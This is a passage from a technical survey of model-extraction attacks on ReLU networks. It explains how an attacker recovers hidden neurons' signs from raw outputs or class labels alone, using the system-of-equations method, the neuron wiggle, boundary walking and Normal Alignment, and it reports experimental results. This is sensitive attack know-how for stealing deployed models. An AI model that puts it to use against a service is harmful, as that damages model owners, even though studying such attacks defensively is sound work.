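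This usually stops working at the third layer. To keep all the dimensions, the attacker would also need every second-layer neuron to be active, and there may be no input that activates them all. For example, a second-layer neuron whose weights and bias are all negative is never active. If about half of the neurons in each layer from the second onward are active, the method works only if the third layer and each layer after it have at most half as many neurons as the layer before. Hidden layers of 256, 256, 128 and 64 neurons would just meet this condition. The CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons in every hidden layer does not, since the space of control at its third layer has only about 80 dimensions on average.

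Exact recovery can still be possible in the layers after an expanding one. In a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 200 and 50 neurons, exact recovery fails at the first layer. But if half of that layer's neurons are active, the space of control at the second layer can have up to 100 dimensions, twice the 50 that exact recovery requires there. The attacker must still find the first layer's signs by another method before moving on to the second.

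Liu and colleagues say that SOE usually works only on the first layer, but Canales-Martínez and colleagues used it to recover the signs of two layers. The difference is probably due to the choice of input. At a random input, half of the first-layer neurons are inactive, so a second layer of the same width fails the rank condition. The second layer meets the condition at an input chosen to make every first-layer neuron active, but that input may lie outside the range that a real service accepts.

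### Queries and running time

SOE needs d + 1 queries for a layer of d neurons, one at the starting input and one for each direction. The computation grows with d³, as is usual for solving d linear equations. The following figures are from 2023 experiments by Canales-Martínez and colleagues and cover only the signs. The SOE times are measurements, the Freeze figure is an estimate, and the query counts follow from the d + 1 formula.

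| Network | Layers under attack | Freeze | SOE | Sign combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | the only hidden layer | about 6·10¹⁰ operations | 129 queries, 6.77 s | 2¹²⁸ |
| CIFAR-10, eight layers of 256 | first and second | – | 257 queries and 16 s per layer | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 100-200-200-200-10 | first | not applicable | not applicable | 2²⁰⁰ |

SOE found all 256 signs correctly in both CIFAR-10 layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues gave the neurons of the 784-128-1 network random weight vectors of length 1, rather than training the network to classify digits, and chose the biases so that each neuron was active half the time. Neurons in trained networks can be less evenly balanced between active and inactive.

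Recovering the signs for this architecture takes 129 queries, which is negligible next to the millions in Carlini and colleagues' whole attack. No exhaustive search over the 2¹²⁸ sign combinations is needed.

Freeze's disadvantage in the table is also larger than it has to be. The estimate of 128·784³ operations counts solving a separate system of equations for each neuron, but all of these systems have the same matrix ÂM, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and reuse it. The attacker could also test every neuron from the same starting input, which takes d + 1 queries, as many as SOE. Carlini and colleagues instead used a separate critical point for each neuron, with up to three queries at each.

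Rounding complicates both methods. Checking that a step has not crossed another neuron's boundary takes extra queries, and coefficients that should be zero come out slightly different from zero. Canales-Martínez and colleagues treated coefficients below a small threshold as zero. This worked in all their networks, but they expected zero and nonzero coefficients to become harder to tell apart as depth increases.

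Nearly parallel signatures make this problem worse. Suppose a layer has two neurons with signatures (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), and only the first is active, with coefficient 1, so the true gradient is (1, 0). If the attacker measures (1, 0.000001), the second neuron's coefficient comes out as 0.001, a thousand times the error in the gradient. The rank condition holds here, but the threshold has to be well above 0.001.

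### Combining equations from several regions

The rank condition limits what the attacker can learn in one linear region. Liu and colleagues raise the rank by combining equations from several regions. The unknown vector c depends only on the states of neurons in the layer under attack and later layers. If two regions differ only in the states of neurons in earlier layers, M changes but c does not, so the attacker can solve the equations from both regions together.

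For example, let the second layer consist of R, which has weights (1, 1) on the outputs of P and Q and bias −3, and a neuron U with weights (1, −1) and bias −10. The network adds up the outputs of R and U. At (−2, 4), only P is active in the first layer, with an output of 4. At (1, −2), only Q is active, also with an output of 4. Each point gives one equation, for a unit change in P's output and in Q's output respectively:

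c_R + c_U = 1 and c_R − c_U = 1.

Neither equation is enough alone, but together they give c_R = 1 and c_U = 0. U is therefore inactive at both points.

The attacker can check from the signatures that R and U have not switched between the two points. If there are further layers, it must also make sure that no neuron in them has switched, without knowing those layers yet. Liu and colleagues therefore search random lines for a long stretch that crosses boundaries of earlier neurons but none of later ones. They start from the middle of this stretch and explore in many directions to collect more regions. This works best near the end of the network, where fewer later neurons have to stay in the same state.

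In Liu and colleagues' digit-recognition network, which has eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the combined equations reached full rank in several layers, including the fourth, fifth and eighth. Solving the equations alone was enough to find the signs in those layers, even though the network does not contract after its first layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, which has layers of 256 neurons, there were still too few combined equations, and they had to find some of the signs with a statistical method.

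## Recovering signs from many switching points

When equations from one neighbourhood do not determine the signs, the attacker has to combine evidence from many critical points. Carlini and colleagues did this by exhaustive search. Later methods guess each neuron's sign at many critical points and take a majority vote.

### Trying every combination of signs

An attacker can easily test a guess of all d neuron signs in the last hidden layer. With the guess, it can compute the layer's outputs for any input. The network's output is a weighted sum of these plus a bias, so the attacker can query more than d + 1 inputs and use least squares to check whether any weights and bias fit.

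In earlier layers, the attacker would have to try to recover the whole next layer under each guess, with new queries every time. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by collecting critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. At each of these points, the current layer's outputs h satisfy w·h + b = 0, where w and b are that neuron's weights and bias. The vectors h computed under the right guess all lie on one hyperplane. The attacker collects the points once and tests every guess on them without further queries.

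For neuron R from the earlier example, three critical points are enough. The table shows the outputs of P and Q that the attacker computes at each point.

| Guess | (0, 2.5) | (1.5, 1) | (1, −1) | On one line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both signs right | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 3) | yes |
| P reversed | (0, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (3, 3) | no |
| Q reversed | (3, 1.5) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| both reversed | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | no |

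Two points would not be enough, because any two points lie on a line. A layer of d neurons needs at least d + 1 points for the same reason. The points must also lie on both sides of every neuron's critical hyperplane. Otherwise some guess makes a neuron's output zero at every point, and the points all lie on the hyperplane where that output is zero, even if the guess is wrong. Carlini and colleagues get a varied set of points by following the next-layer neuron's boundary across its bends.

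The number of points grows linearly with the layer's width, but each additional neuron doubles the number of guesses. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, timed the search on the second layer of small networks trained on random data. The search took a little over three minutes for 20 neurons. They put the time at about 36 hours for 25 neurons and about two months for 30.

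### The neuron wiggle

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a method they call the neuron wiggle, which tests one neuron at a time. At a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker moves the layer's input parallel to the neuron's weight vector, because for a step of fixed length this changes the neuron's value most. In deeper layers the attacker may be unable to move in exactly that direction, so it projects the signature onto the space of control and computes an input change Δ that produces the projected step.

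The attacker then queries x* + Δ and x* − Δ and compares how much the output changes on each side. The ReLU blocks the target neuron's contribution on the inactive side, so the attacker guesses that the neuron is active on the side with the larger change. The attacker does not need to know the sign in advance, because reversing the signature only swaps the two queries.

The method can fail because other neurons in the layer also change. Suppose a step towards the active side changes the output by t through the target and by r through the other active neurons. The total change is t + r on the active side and −r on the inactive side, so the guess is right exactly when

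|t + r| > |r|.

If t and r have the same sign, this always holds. If they have opposite signs, it holds only if |t| > 2|r|, so the target's contribution must be more than twice as large as the other neurons' combined contribution.

At (2, 0) in the running example, a step of (0.1, 0.2) is parallel to P's weights. It changes P's value by 0.5 and Q's by −0.1, so t = 2·0.5 = 1 and r = 3·(−0.1) = −0.3. The output changes by 0.7 after this step and by 0.3 after the opposite one. The attacker correctly concludes that P is active at (2.1, 0.2).

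If P's outgoing weight were 0.5 instead of 2, t would be 0.25. The changes would be −0.05 and 0.3, and the attacker would choose the wrong side. The guess is right for any outgoing weight above 1.2. It is also right for any negative weight, because t and r then have the same sign.

The wiggle is consistent with the proof that local measurements cannot determine the sign. The changes of 0.7 and 0.3 also fit a network in which P is active on the other side and the remaining neurons contribute 0.7 to the forward step. Inferring the sign from the wiggle requires assuming that the other neurons contribute less. This assumption concerns the inactive-side gradient and can be wrong at any single critical point.

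### Voting over many critical points

To make the guess more reliable, the attacker repeats the test at many critical points of the same neuron and takes the majority result. The confidence is the share of tests that agree with the majority, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Voting helps because an output coefficient depends on which later neurons are active, so the coefficients of the target and its neighbours can change in size and sign between critical points. A combination that is unfavourable at one point may therefore become favourable at another.

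Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate how strongly the target neuron stands out in a layer of n neurons with random weight vectors of length 1. If the attacker fully controls the layer's input, a step along the target's weight vector changes each other neuron by only about 1/√n as much as the target, so the changes in all the other neurons combined are about as large as the target's. If the attacker controls only m of the n dimensions, the target's change shrinks by a factor of about √(m/n), while the changes in the other neurons stay roughly the same. Losing half the dimensions therefore reduces the target's change by only about 30%, whereas a system of equations stops having a unique solution as soon as the rank is too low.

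A rough model assumes that the output coefficients are independent Gaussians, half of the other neurons are active, and the attacker controls 68 of 256 dimensions, as it typically does in the deeper layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Under these assumptions, a single test gives the correct sign about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over 200 independent tests does so about 99.9% of the time.

Additional outputs make each test more reliable because the coefficients are less likely to be unfavourable for all outputs at once. The attacker compares the lengths of the two vectors of output changes. In the same model, ten outputs raise the success rate of a single test from 61% to about 86%.

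The method works less well in a layer that is much wider than the narrowest layer before it, because the attacker then controls too small a share of the dimensions. Very narrow layers are also difficult because random weight vectors are more likely to point in similar directions when there are few dimensions, so a step meant for one neuron also moves others a lot.

Each test takes three queries, one at the critical point and one on each side of it. With 200 points per neuron, a layer of 256 neurons needs 153,600 queries, plus those that check whether a step has crossed another boundary. SOE, the system of equations from the previous section, needs 257.

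### The last hidden layer

Every neuron in the last hidden layer feeds directly into the network's output through fixed weights. The output coefficients are therefore the same at every critical point, so a neuron with a small outgoing weight remains hard to test however many points the attacker uses.

Suppose again that P has the outgoing weight 0.5. The wiggle gives the wrong sign at every critical point of P with x₁ > 0, because Q is active there, and the right sign where x₁ < 0, because Q is inactive and contributes nothing. The result of the vote therefore depends on where the attacker finds critical points. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that a neuron with bad constant coefficients always gets the wrong sign, but this example shows that the sign can still depend on which neurons are active.

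They use the constant coefficients to set up a separate system of equations. First, the attacker measures each neuron's output coefficient cₖ from the curvature at one of its critical points. As explained earlier, this measurement does not depend on the neuron's sign. Let vₖ(x) be the neuron's value according to its signature, and let sₖ be 1 if the signature has the right sign and 0 if it has the wrong one. The network's output is then

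f(x) = Σ cₖ·[sₖ·ReLU(vₖ(x)) + (1 − sₖ)·ReLU(−vₖ(x))] + b,

where b is the output bias. For any queried input, everything in this equation is known except the signs sₖ and the bias, and the equation is linear in them. A layer of d neurons has d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker queries d + 1 random inputs and solves for all of them together.

In the running example, the inputs (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) give the outputs 3, 14 and 8. With the coefficients 2 and 3, the equations are

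- 4·(1 − s_P) + 3s_Q + b = 3
- 2s_P + 12s_Q + b = 14
- 8s_P + 6·(1 − s_Q) + b = 8

The only solution is s_P = s_Q = 1 and b = 0, so both signatures have the right sign.

The method takes 4d + 1 queries for a network with one output, including those used to measure the coefficients. On the 784-128-1 network from the previous section, it found all 128 signs in 18.6 seconds, nearly three times as long as SOE took. Most of the extra time went into finding critical points, which SOE does not need.

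The system does not always have a unique solution. Since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v, each unknown sₖ is multiplied by cₖvₖ(x). For the tent function, these three terms sum to zero, so reversing all three neurons together still satisfies every equation. More generally, each vₖ is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. If the last hidden layer has more neurons than the layer before it, these functions are linearly dependent, and with one output the linear system has many solutions. Linear algebra alone would then not be enough, though the attacker could still use the fact that each sₖ must be 0 or 1. Additional outputs give more equations for the same signs.

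### The CIFAR-10 experiment of 2023

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their methods on the CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, which has about 1.25 million parameters and classifies 52.5% of test images correctly. They assumed the attacker already knew every signature. They used SOE on the first two layers and the wiggle, with 200 critical points per neuron, on the next five. For the last hidden layer, they used the method designed for it and found all 256 signs in about three minutes.

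For comparison, they also ran the wiggle on all eight layers:

| Hidden layer | Wrong signs out of 256 | Average time per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,121 s |
| 2 | 2 | 185 s |
| 3 | 0 | 219 s |
| 4 | 0 | 295 s |
| 5 | 0 | 201 s |
| 6 | 0 | 269 s |
| 7 | 3 | 234 s |
| 8 | 4 | 384 s |

Only ten of the 2,048 signs were wrong, and all ten were among the 10% with the lowest confidence in their layer. One neuron in the seventh layer had 105 votes for the wrong sign and 95 for the right one. Many others in that layer had at least 190 of their 200 votes for the right sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected that testing more critical points would correct the mistakes.

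They estimate that finding the signs would take about half an hour on a computer with 256 cores. The estimate assigns one neuron to each core and multiplies the average time of about four minutes by eight layers. But a layer isn't finished until its slowest neuron is, and the slowest one in the seventh layer took 684 seconds, nearly three times that layer's average. Even so, this is far faster than trying 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

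The wiggle also works in some expanding layers, where SOE cannot be used. In a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons, it found every sign in the first two hidden layers. Like the 784-128-1 network, this one had random weights and evenly balanced neurons, which matches the assumptions behind the estimate of signal strength.

### Neurons for which more points do not help

Foerster and colleagues combined the signature recovery of 2020 with the wiggle in one program and found that, contrary to an earlier claim, using more critical points did not fix wrong signs for many neurons. The confidence in a sign usually settled after 10 to 15 points, and in many networks the number of correct signs stopped rising after about 25. Neurons with correctly recovered signs typically had a confidence above 0.75, while those with wrong signs averaged 0.64.

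The difficult neurons tend to have weights close to those of other neurons in the same layer. When Foerster and colleagues moved two such neurons away from their neighbours by adding random noise to the weights, the wiggle gave the right signs with high confidence. When they moved the neurons closer, it gave the wrong signs, also with high confidence.

The error condition helps explain this. A neighbour with nearly the same weights changes almost as much as the target in every test. If the neighbour is the only other neuron that matters, the guess is wrong whenever the neighbour is active and its output coefficient has the opposite sign and is more than half as large as the target's. If this happens at most of the target's critical points, the votes share the same error, and a larger sample does not correct it. The 99.9% figure in the rough model depends on the votes being independent.

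Even a few wrong signs can change a network's predictions. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, reversing the sign of one difficult neuron in the second layer reduced agreement with the original network's predictions to 94.5%. Reversing five reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and reversing 28 reduced it to 26.8%. A single wrong sign can also make signature recovery fail in the next layer, so an attacker may not recover a complete network at all.

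Foerster and colleagues therefore propose using that failure as a test. The attacker uses only 15 critical points per neuron, marks signs with a confidence of at most 0.6 as doubtful, and tries to recover the next layer under every combination of the doubtful signs. A wrong combination produces wrong signatures, so the supposed critical points in the next layer are not critical. The program detects this because the output changes by nearly equal and opposite amounts in the two directions.

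This brings back exhaustive search, although for far fewer neurons. Ten doubtful neurons would require 1,024 attempts at the next layer, each with its own queries. In 13 digit-recognition and CIFAR-10 networks, the wiggle got at most four signs wrong. But in four of these networks, one of the neurons with a wrong sign was not among the doubtful ones, so the search would have missed it without another round of voting. Foerster and colleagues did not implement the parallel search. In their experiments, they recovered one layer at a time and assumed that all earlier layers were correct.

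Their timings also indicate that the slowest step is finding signatures, not recovering signs. Sign recovery had looked slower than it was because the program of Canales-Martínez and colleagues used a slow function for its queries. For a second layer of 50 neurons, switching to a faster function cut the time for sign recovery from 845 to 20 seconds with the same 200 points per neuron, and using 15 points cut it to 1.8 seconds. Finding the signatures of the same layer took about three minutes.

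The gap was much larger in networks trained to recognize digits:

| Network | Layer | Time for signatures | Time for signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-64-1, first training run | 2 | 4,650 s | 6.9 s |
| 784-64-64-1, second training run | 2 | 496 s | 6.3 s |
| 784-16-16-16-1 | 3 | about 19 hours | 0.5 s |

The two training runs differed only in their random seed, yet signature recovery took more than nine times as long for one as for the other. Foerster and colleagues attribute the difficulty of trained networks to rarely active neurons, whose switching points are hard to find. Sign recovery was also less sensitive to rounding. It worked about as well when they reduced the recovered weights from 64 bits to 32 or 16.

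### Combining votes with equations

Exhaustive search over doubtful neurons takes a lot of computation if there are many of them. In the digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, Liu and colleagues found that between three and five neurons in each layer from the third onwards had a confidence below 0.75. They avoid the search by combining the wiggle with SOE.

Suppose that around some input x, the attacker has only r independent equations for the d output coefficients of a layer, so it needs to eliminate d − r unknowns. An inactive neuron has a coefficient of zero, so the attacker removes the coefficients of neurons that are inactive at x according to the wiggle, starting with those whose signs have the highest confidence. Once the remaining system has a unique solution, that solution shows which of the other neurons are active. This gives the attacker the signs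 of the doubtful neurons without relying on their own votes.

In the earlier example with the third neuron T, the gradient (3, −3) at the origin allowed the coefficients −t for P, 3 − t for Q and t for T, for any number t. If the wiggle shows with high confidence that P is inactive at the origin, t must be zero. The coefficients of Q and T are then 3 and 0, so Q is active and T is inactive.

For this to work, at least d − r neurons must be inactive at x. Liu and colleagues easily found suitable inputs in all their networks by running random inputs through the part they had already recovered. They choose among these inputs in two ways. The first is to pick the input that makes the least confident vote they have to use as strong as possible, which is best suited to early layers, where the rank is still high. The second, better suited to deeper layers, is to pick an input in an area where the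 attacker can combine equations from many regions, as described in the previous section.

In the network with eight neurons per layer, the wiggle alone got 44 of the 56 signs right in layers two to eight. The combination got all 56 right, including those in the three layers where the equations alone were enough.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 network of 2023, using one million critical points in total instead of 200 for each neuron. The wiggle alone produced 15 wrong signs in layers two to eight, whereas both versions of the combined method produced none. However, both versions relied on some weak votes, with a lowest confidence of 0.62 for the first strategy and 0.56 for the second. Foerster and colleagues would have treated a neuron at 0.56 as doubtful. These votes happened to be right, but a single wrong one could spoil the solution for other neurons in the layer.

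These sign tests assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers correctly. The complete attacks, which start from queries alone, succeeded on the two networks described earlier, each with eight layers of eight neurons. Liu and colleagues call this the first complete extraction that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps grows only polynomially, but there is no proof that the votes will be right or that a suitable input always exists.

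The remaining errors in the two copies come mainly from missing weights, not from wrong signs or rounding. As Liu and colleagues excluded more of the worst inputs, the largest output error fell steeply at first, then levelled off once they had excluded about a quarter of the inputs. A missing weight affects the output on roughly the same share of inputs.

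## Recovering weights and signs from class labels alone

An attacker with hard-label access sees only the predicted class. The class is usually the same on both sides of a switching point, so most switching points can't be detected from the replies. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier papers on exact extraction had named hiding the outputs as a defence. But the attacker can still locate the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and its shape depends on the hidden neurons.

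### Dual points

Within one linear region, every class score is an affine function of the input, so the decision boundary between two classes is flat there. The boundary usually changes direction where it enters another region.

Suppose the running example sorts inputs into three classes: A if f is below 9, B if f is between 9 and 18, and C if f is above 18. (The class scores 0, f − 9 and 2f − 27 have this effect.) The boundary between A and B has three straight pieces:

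- x₁ − x₂ = 2, where only Q is active;
- 5x₁ + x₂ = 10, where P and Q are both active;
- x₁ + 2x₂ = 6.5, where only P is active.

The decision boundary bends at (2, 0), which lies on P's line, and at (1.5, 2.5), which lies on Q's. Carlini and colleagues call such inputs dual points because they lie on both a decision boundary and an activation boundary. A vanishingly small share of critical points are dual points, but they are the ones an attacker can detect from labels.

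To find a point where the decision boundary bends, the attacker takes two inputs of different classes and repeatedly halves the segment between them to locate the class change precisely. It then finds a second boundary point nearby and follows the line through the two points until the boundary leaves that line.

The attacker also measures the boundary's normal, the vector perpendicular to it, on each side of the bend by taking a small step along one coordinate and searching along another until the class changes again. On the piece 5x₁ + x₂ = 10, a step of 0.1 along x₂ requires a change of −0.02 in x₁, so the normal's entries are in the ratio 5 to 1. The labels on the two sides of the boundary show which way the normal points.

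Every entry needs its own search, and each query in a search yields only one binary digit. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that, on networks with 784 inputs, finding each dual point took about 266,000 queries, compared with about 3,100 for each critical point with raw outputs.

### From dual points to a signature

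A normal has the same direction as the gradient of the difference between the two competing class scores. Let g now be this gradient on the inactive side of the switching neuron, w the neuron's weight vector, and c its output coefficient in the score difference. The two normals at a dual point are then proportional to g and g + c·w.

With raw outputs, the attacker subtracts one gradient from the other and obtains c·w. With labels alone, the attacker cannot do this because labels do not reveal the gradients' lengths. At (2, 0), the normals point along (1, −1) and (5, 1). Subtracting three times the first from the second gives (2, 4), which is a multiple of P's weights, but subtracting it once gives (4, 2), which is not.

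A second dual point of P lies at (4, −1), where the boundary between B and C crosses P's line. The line through (2, 0) and (4, −1) is x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, so P has the signature (1, 2) with bias −2.

The same reasoning works for a network with d inputs. The decision boundary and the activation boundary then meet in a flat piece of dimension d − 2, and w is perpendicular to every direction in it. This gives d − 2 equations for the d − 1 unknown ratios between the weights. For a first-layer neuron, a second dual point usually provides the last equation, since w is also perpendicular to the line between the two points. For a deeper neuron, the attacker multiplies these directions by the matrix M of the recovered layers and combines more dual points until the equations determine all the weights.

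The attacker does not know which dual points belong to the same neuron, so it tests pairs of them for a common solution. As with raw outputs, dual points of later neurons can pass this test. Ito and colleagues found another source of false matches that exists only with labels: two dual points of different neurons may lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, and the test then returns the boundary's normal as a signature. In the example, (2, 0) belongs to P and (1.5, 2.5) to Q, and the line through them, 5x₁ + x₂ = 10, is not the critical line of any neuron.

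To remove such cases, they reject a candidate signature if it is nearly parallel to one of the two measured normals at more than 99% of its dual points. To remove candidates from later layers, they calculate where else the supposed activation boundary should meet the decision boundary and check for a bend there.

### The sign ambiguity at a dual point

Labels depend only on the outputs, so two interpretations of a kink that predict the same outputs also predict the same labels, and the ambiguity proof for raw outputs still applies. At a single dual point, labels give even less information than raw outputs. Near (2, 0), the attacker would see the same classes if the gradient were (1, −1) on one side and (5, 1) on the other, and the neuron switched along 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. The dual point alone therefore determines neither the neuron's critical line nor its active side.

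Once several dual points have given the signature, the attacker can work out the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. The difference between the gradients must be a multiple of (1, 2), so the gradients must be (3, −3) and (5, 1) times a common factor. Apart from that factor, the attacker now knows as much about this kink as it would from raw outputs, and P's sign is still open.

### Exhaustive search and equations for labels

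Chen and colleagues were the first to try to extract a functionally equivalent copy of a network from its labels alone. Their attack applies to networks with a single output, whose sign gives the class. Multiplying this output by a positive constant changes no label, so they accept a copy whose output is a positive multiple of the original's.

At each boundary point, the attacker measures the local affine function up to a positive factor. For a network of n neurons, the attacker can recover all the parameters from these measurements at n + 1 suitable combinations of active and inactive neurons. But the attacker cannot tell from labels which neurons are active at a given point, so the attack produces many candidate networks and discards those whose affine functions do not match the measured ones, which takes exponential time.

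According to Carlini and colleagues, this limited the experiments to networks of at most four neurons in two hidden layers. Chen and colleagues report attacks on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. Both figures can be correct, since four neurons with 25,000 inputs each have 100,000 weights.

An attacker who can control the layer's input freely enough can again find the signs by solving equations. In 2025, Canales-Martínez and Santos adapted SOE, the system of equations for a whole layer, to labels. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the attacker starts at a point on the decision boundary and moves along the flat piece of the boundary that contains it. The score difference stays at zero, so each move gives an equation c·y = 0, where y lists the changes in the neurons' values and c lists their output coefficients. For a layer of d neurons, d − 1 independent equations determine c up to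 a constant factor, and the zeros in c identify the inactive neurons.

At (1, −1), for example, the boundary follows x₁ − x₂ = 2. A step of (0.1, 0.1) along it changes P's value by 0.3 and leaves Q's unchanged, so 0.3c_P = 0 and P is inactive there. P's signature is −3 at this point, so its sign is right.

The method needs the same rank as SOE with raw outputs, so it usually works only on the first layer. Ito and colleagues apply the same idea at a dual point. The normal on the inactive side is a combination of the other neurons' weight vectors, whereas the normal on the active side usually is not. In a first layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, this test can determine a neuron's sign from one dual point without knowing the sign of any other neuron.

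### Walking along the decision boundary

For the remaining layers, Carlini and colleagues looked for a substitute for the neuron wiggle, which compares how much the output changes on the two sides of a critical point. Attackers who see only labels cannot measure that change, but they can measure how far they must move before a neuron in a later layer switches, because the decision boundary bends at that point.

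The method, called boundary walking or Future Toggle, starts at a dual point. The attacker walks along the decision boundary on one side, in the direction closest to the target neuron's weight vector, and then on the other side in the opposite direction. When the boundary bends, the attacker uses the recovered layers to check whether a known neuron has switched. If one has, the attacker measures the new normal and walks on. Otherwise, the attacker attributes the bend to a later layer and records the total distance walked. The side with the shorter distance gets one vote for being the active side.

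This rule makes sense because an equal step changes the layer's outputs more on the side where the target neuron is active. The squared length of the change is the sum of the squared changes of all active neurons, and this sum includes the target neuron only on its active side. Neurons in later layers therefore tend to reach zero sooner on that side.

The running example is an extreme case of this effect. On P's inactive side, the walk from (2, 0) follows x₁ − x₂ = 2, where P outputs 0 and Q outputs 3 at every point. A later layer would receive the same input throughout, so none of its neurons could switch. On P's active side, both outputs change. In a layer with many neurons, the outputs of other neurons change on both sides, so the difference between the distances becomes small and unreliable.

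Tang and colleagues measured how small it is on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a fourth of 64. They tested ten neurons per layer, with 1,000 dual points each, and used the network's parameters to identify bends and check the votes.

| Hidden layer | Bends from known neurons per dual point | Dual points that gave a vote | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
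| 1 | 0.87 | 99.7% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 1.58 | 94.7% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 6.73 | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 12.45 | 3.2% | 52.8% |

At each bend caused by a known neuron, the attacker must measure a new normal, which takes 3,071 searches in this network. The attacker discards a dual point if the walk gets too long. This happens most often in the last hidden layer, where there are no later neurons and the walk has to continue until it meets another decision boundary.

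If votes are independent and each has a 55% chance of being correct, then by a standard bound about 920 votes are enough for the majority to be right with 99% probability. If each has a 70% chance, 58 votes are enough.

Carlini and colleagues presented boundary walking at Eurocrypt 2025 as part of the first hard-label attack that needs only polynomially many queries and steps. They reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with the same layer widths as in the table. According to Ito and colleagues, however, the experiments on trained networks were white-box. Carlini and colleagues computed the normals from the network's parameters and detected switches from its internal states. Their result therefore shows that the distances contain information about the signs if there is no measurement error, but not that someone with labels alone could have extracted this network.

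### Comparing the two normals

Two September 2026 preprints avoid the walk and determine the sign from normals the attacker has already measured. Neither lists a conference or journal that has reviewed it.

Tang and colleagues start from the lengths of the two gradients. The gradient is g + c·w on the active side and g on the inactive side. If c·w points in a random direction relative to g, adding it makes the vector longer on average. At (2, 0), the gradient's length is √26 (about 5.1) on P's active side and √18 (about 4.2) on its inactive side.

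The attacker can't measure these lengths from labels, but can compare angles instead. The two gradients differ only by a multiple of w, so they have the same component perpendicular to w. The longer one therefore has a larger component along w and lies closer to the line through w. Normal Alignment computes the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between each normal and the signature, then votes for the side with the larger value. For P, the values are about 0.61 for (5, 1) and 0.32 for (1, −1), so the vote is correct.

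Normal Alignment makes the same comparison as the neuron wiggle, but applies it to the difference between two class scores. The dot products of the two gradients with (1, 2) are 7 and −3, and the wiggle at (2, 0) changed the output by 0.7 and 0.3. The two methods also fail in the same cases. If P's outgoing weight were 0.5, the dot products would be −0.5 and −3, and Normal Alignment would choose the wrong side.

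In deeper layers, the attacker first expresses both normals in the layer's input space and projects the signature onto the space of control, as the wiggle does. Let u be the projected weight vector of the target neuron, and let τ be the sum of the squared inner products of u with the projected weight vectors of the other active neurons. Tang and colleagues assume that the output coefficients are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance. They then prove that a vote is correct with probability

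1/2 + (1/π)·arcsin(‖u‖² / √(‖u‖⁴ + 4τ)).

If the other weight vectors are all perpendicular to u, then τ is zero and the vote is always correct. The more they align with u, the closer the probability of a correct vote gets to one half. For a wide layer with random weight vectors of length 1, half of the neurons active and full control over the layer's input, the formula gives a probability of about 70%.

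They tested this on four CIFAR-10 networks, each with 192 inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 64, 128 or 256 neurons. On average, the formula predicted that 66.0% of votes would be correct, and 70.1% were. With 200 dual points per neuron, the majority vote was right for 1,417 of the 1,440 neurons. Fifteen of the 23 failures were in the third layer of the widest network.

### Normal Alignment combined with equations

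To resolve the remaining signs, Tang and colleagues combine votes with equations, as Liu and colleagues did with raw outputs. The votes now come from Normal Alignment, and the additional equations come from other points on the boundary between the same two classes.

With labels, this needs one more step, because the gradient has a different unknown length at each point. If n is the measured normal of length 1, the coefficients must combine the neurons' signatures into some multiple of n. The attacker therefore only requires that the part of this combination perpendicular to n be zero:

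(I − nnᵀ)·(ÂM)ᵀ·c = 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, the rows of Â are the signatures, and M is the matrix of the recovered layers at that point. The unknown length no longer appears, so equations from different points share the unknown c.

The main test used a CIFAR-10 network with 192 inputs, eight hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs. The table gives the number of correct signs in each layer. Normal Alignment had 200 dual points per neuron and boundary walking had 1,000.

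| Hidden layer | Normal Alignment | Normal Alignment with equations | Walking | Walking with equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 60 | 64 | 61 | 64 |
| 5 | 62 | 64 | 59 | 54 |
| 6 | 62 | 64 | 57 | 64 |
| 7 | 60 | 64 | 54 | 55 |
| 8 | 61 | 64 | 47 | 40 |
| All | 495 | 512 | 470 | 469 |

The equations corrected all 17 of Normal Alignment's mistakes but did not improve the total for boundary walking. They helped boundary walking in the fourth, sixth and seventh layers but made its results worse in the fifth and eighth, probably because wrong votes made the attacker remove nonzero coefficients.

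The ranking of votes by confidence also matters if the attacker falls back on exhaustive search. In the eighth layer, boundary walking's most confident wrong vote ranked 13th among the 64 neurons. A search starting with the least confident neurons would have to include 52 neurons to correct it, or 2⁵² combinations. With Normal Alignment alone, the worst layer would have required 2¹⁵ combinations.

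In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Tang and colleagues computed the normals from the network's parameters rather than from black-box queries. The normals therefore had no measurement error, and the query counts (2^31.1 with Normal Alignment and 2^35.5 with walking) are estimates. They also assumed that the attacker already knew all signatures and had recovered all earlier layers correctly.

In a second experiment, they measured the normals with actual label queries. The network classified digits reduced to 64 pixels and had hidden layers of 96, 96, 96 and 32 neurons. Normal Alignment alone found 307 of 320 signs, and with equations it found all of them. Walking with equations found 296. This comparison puts boundary walking at a disadvantage, because this version of the walk discarded a dual point as soon as it met a switch of a known neuron, whereas the original method walks on. In the third layer,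 only about 11% of the dual points yielded a vote.

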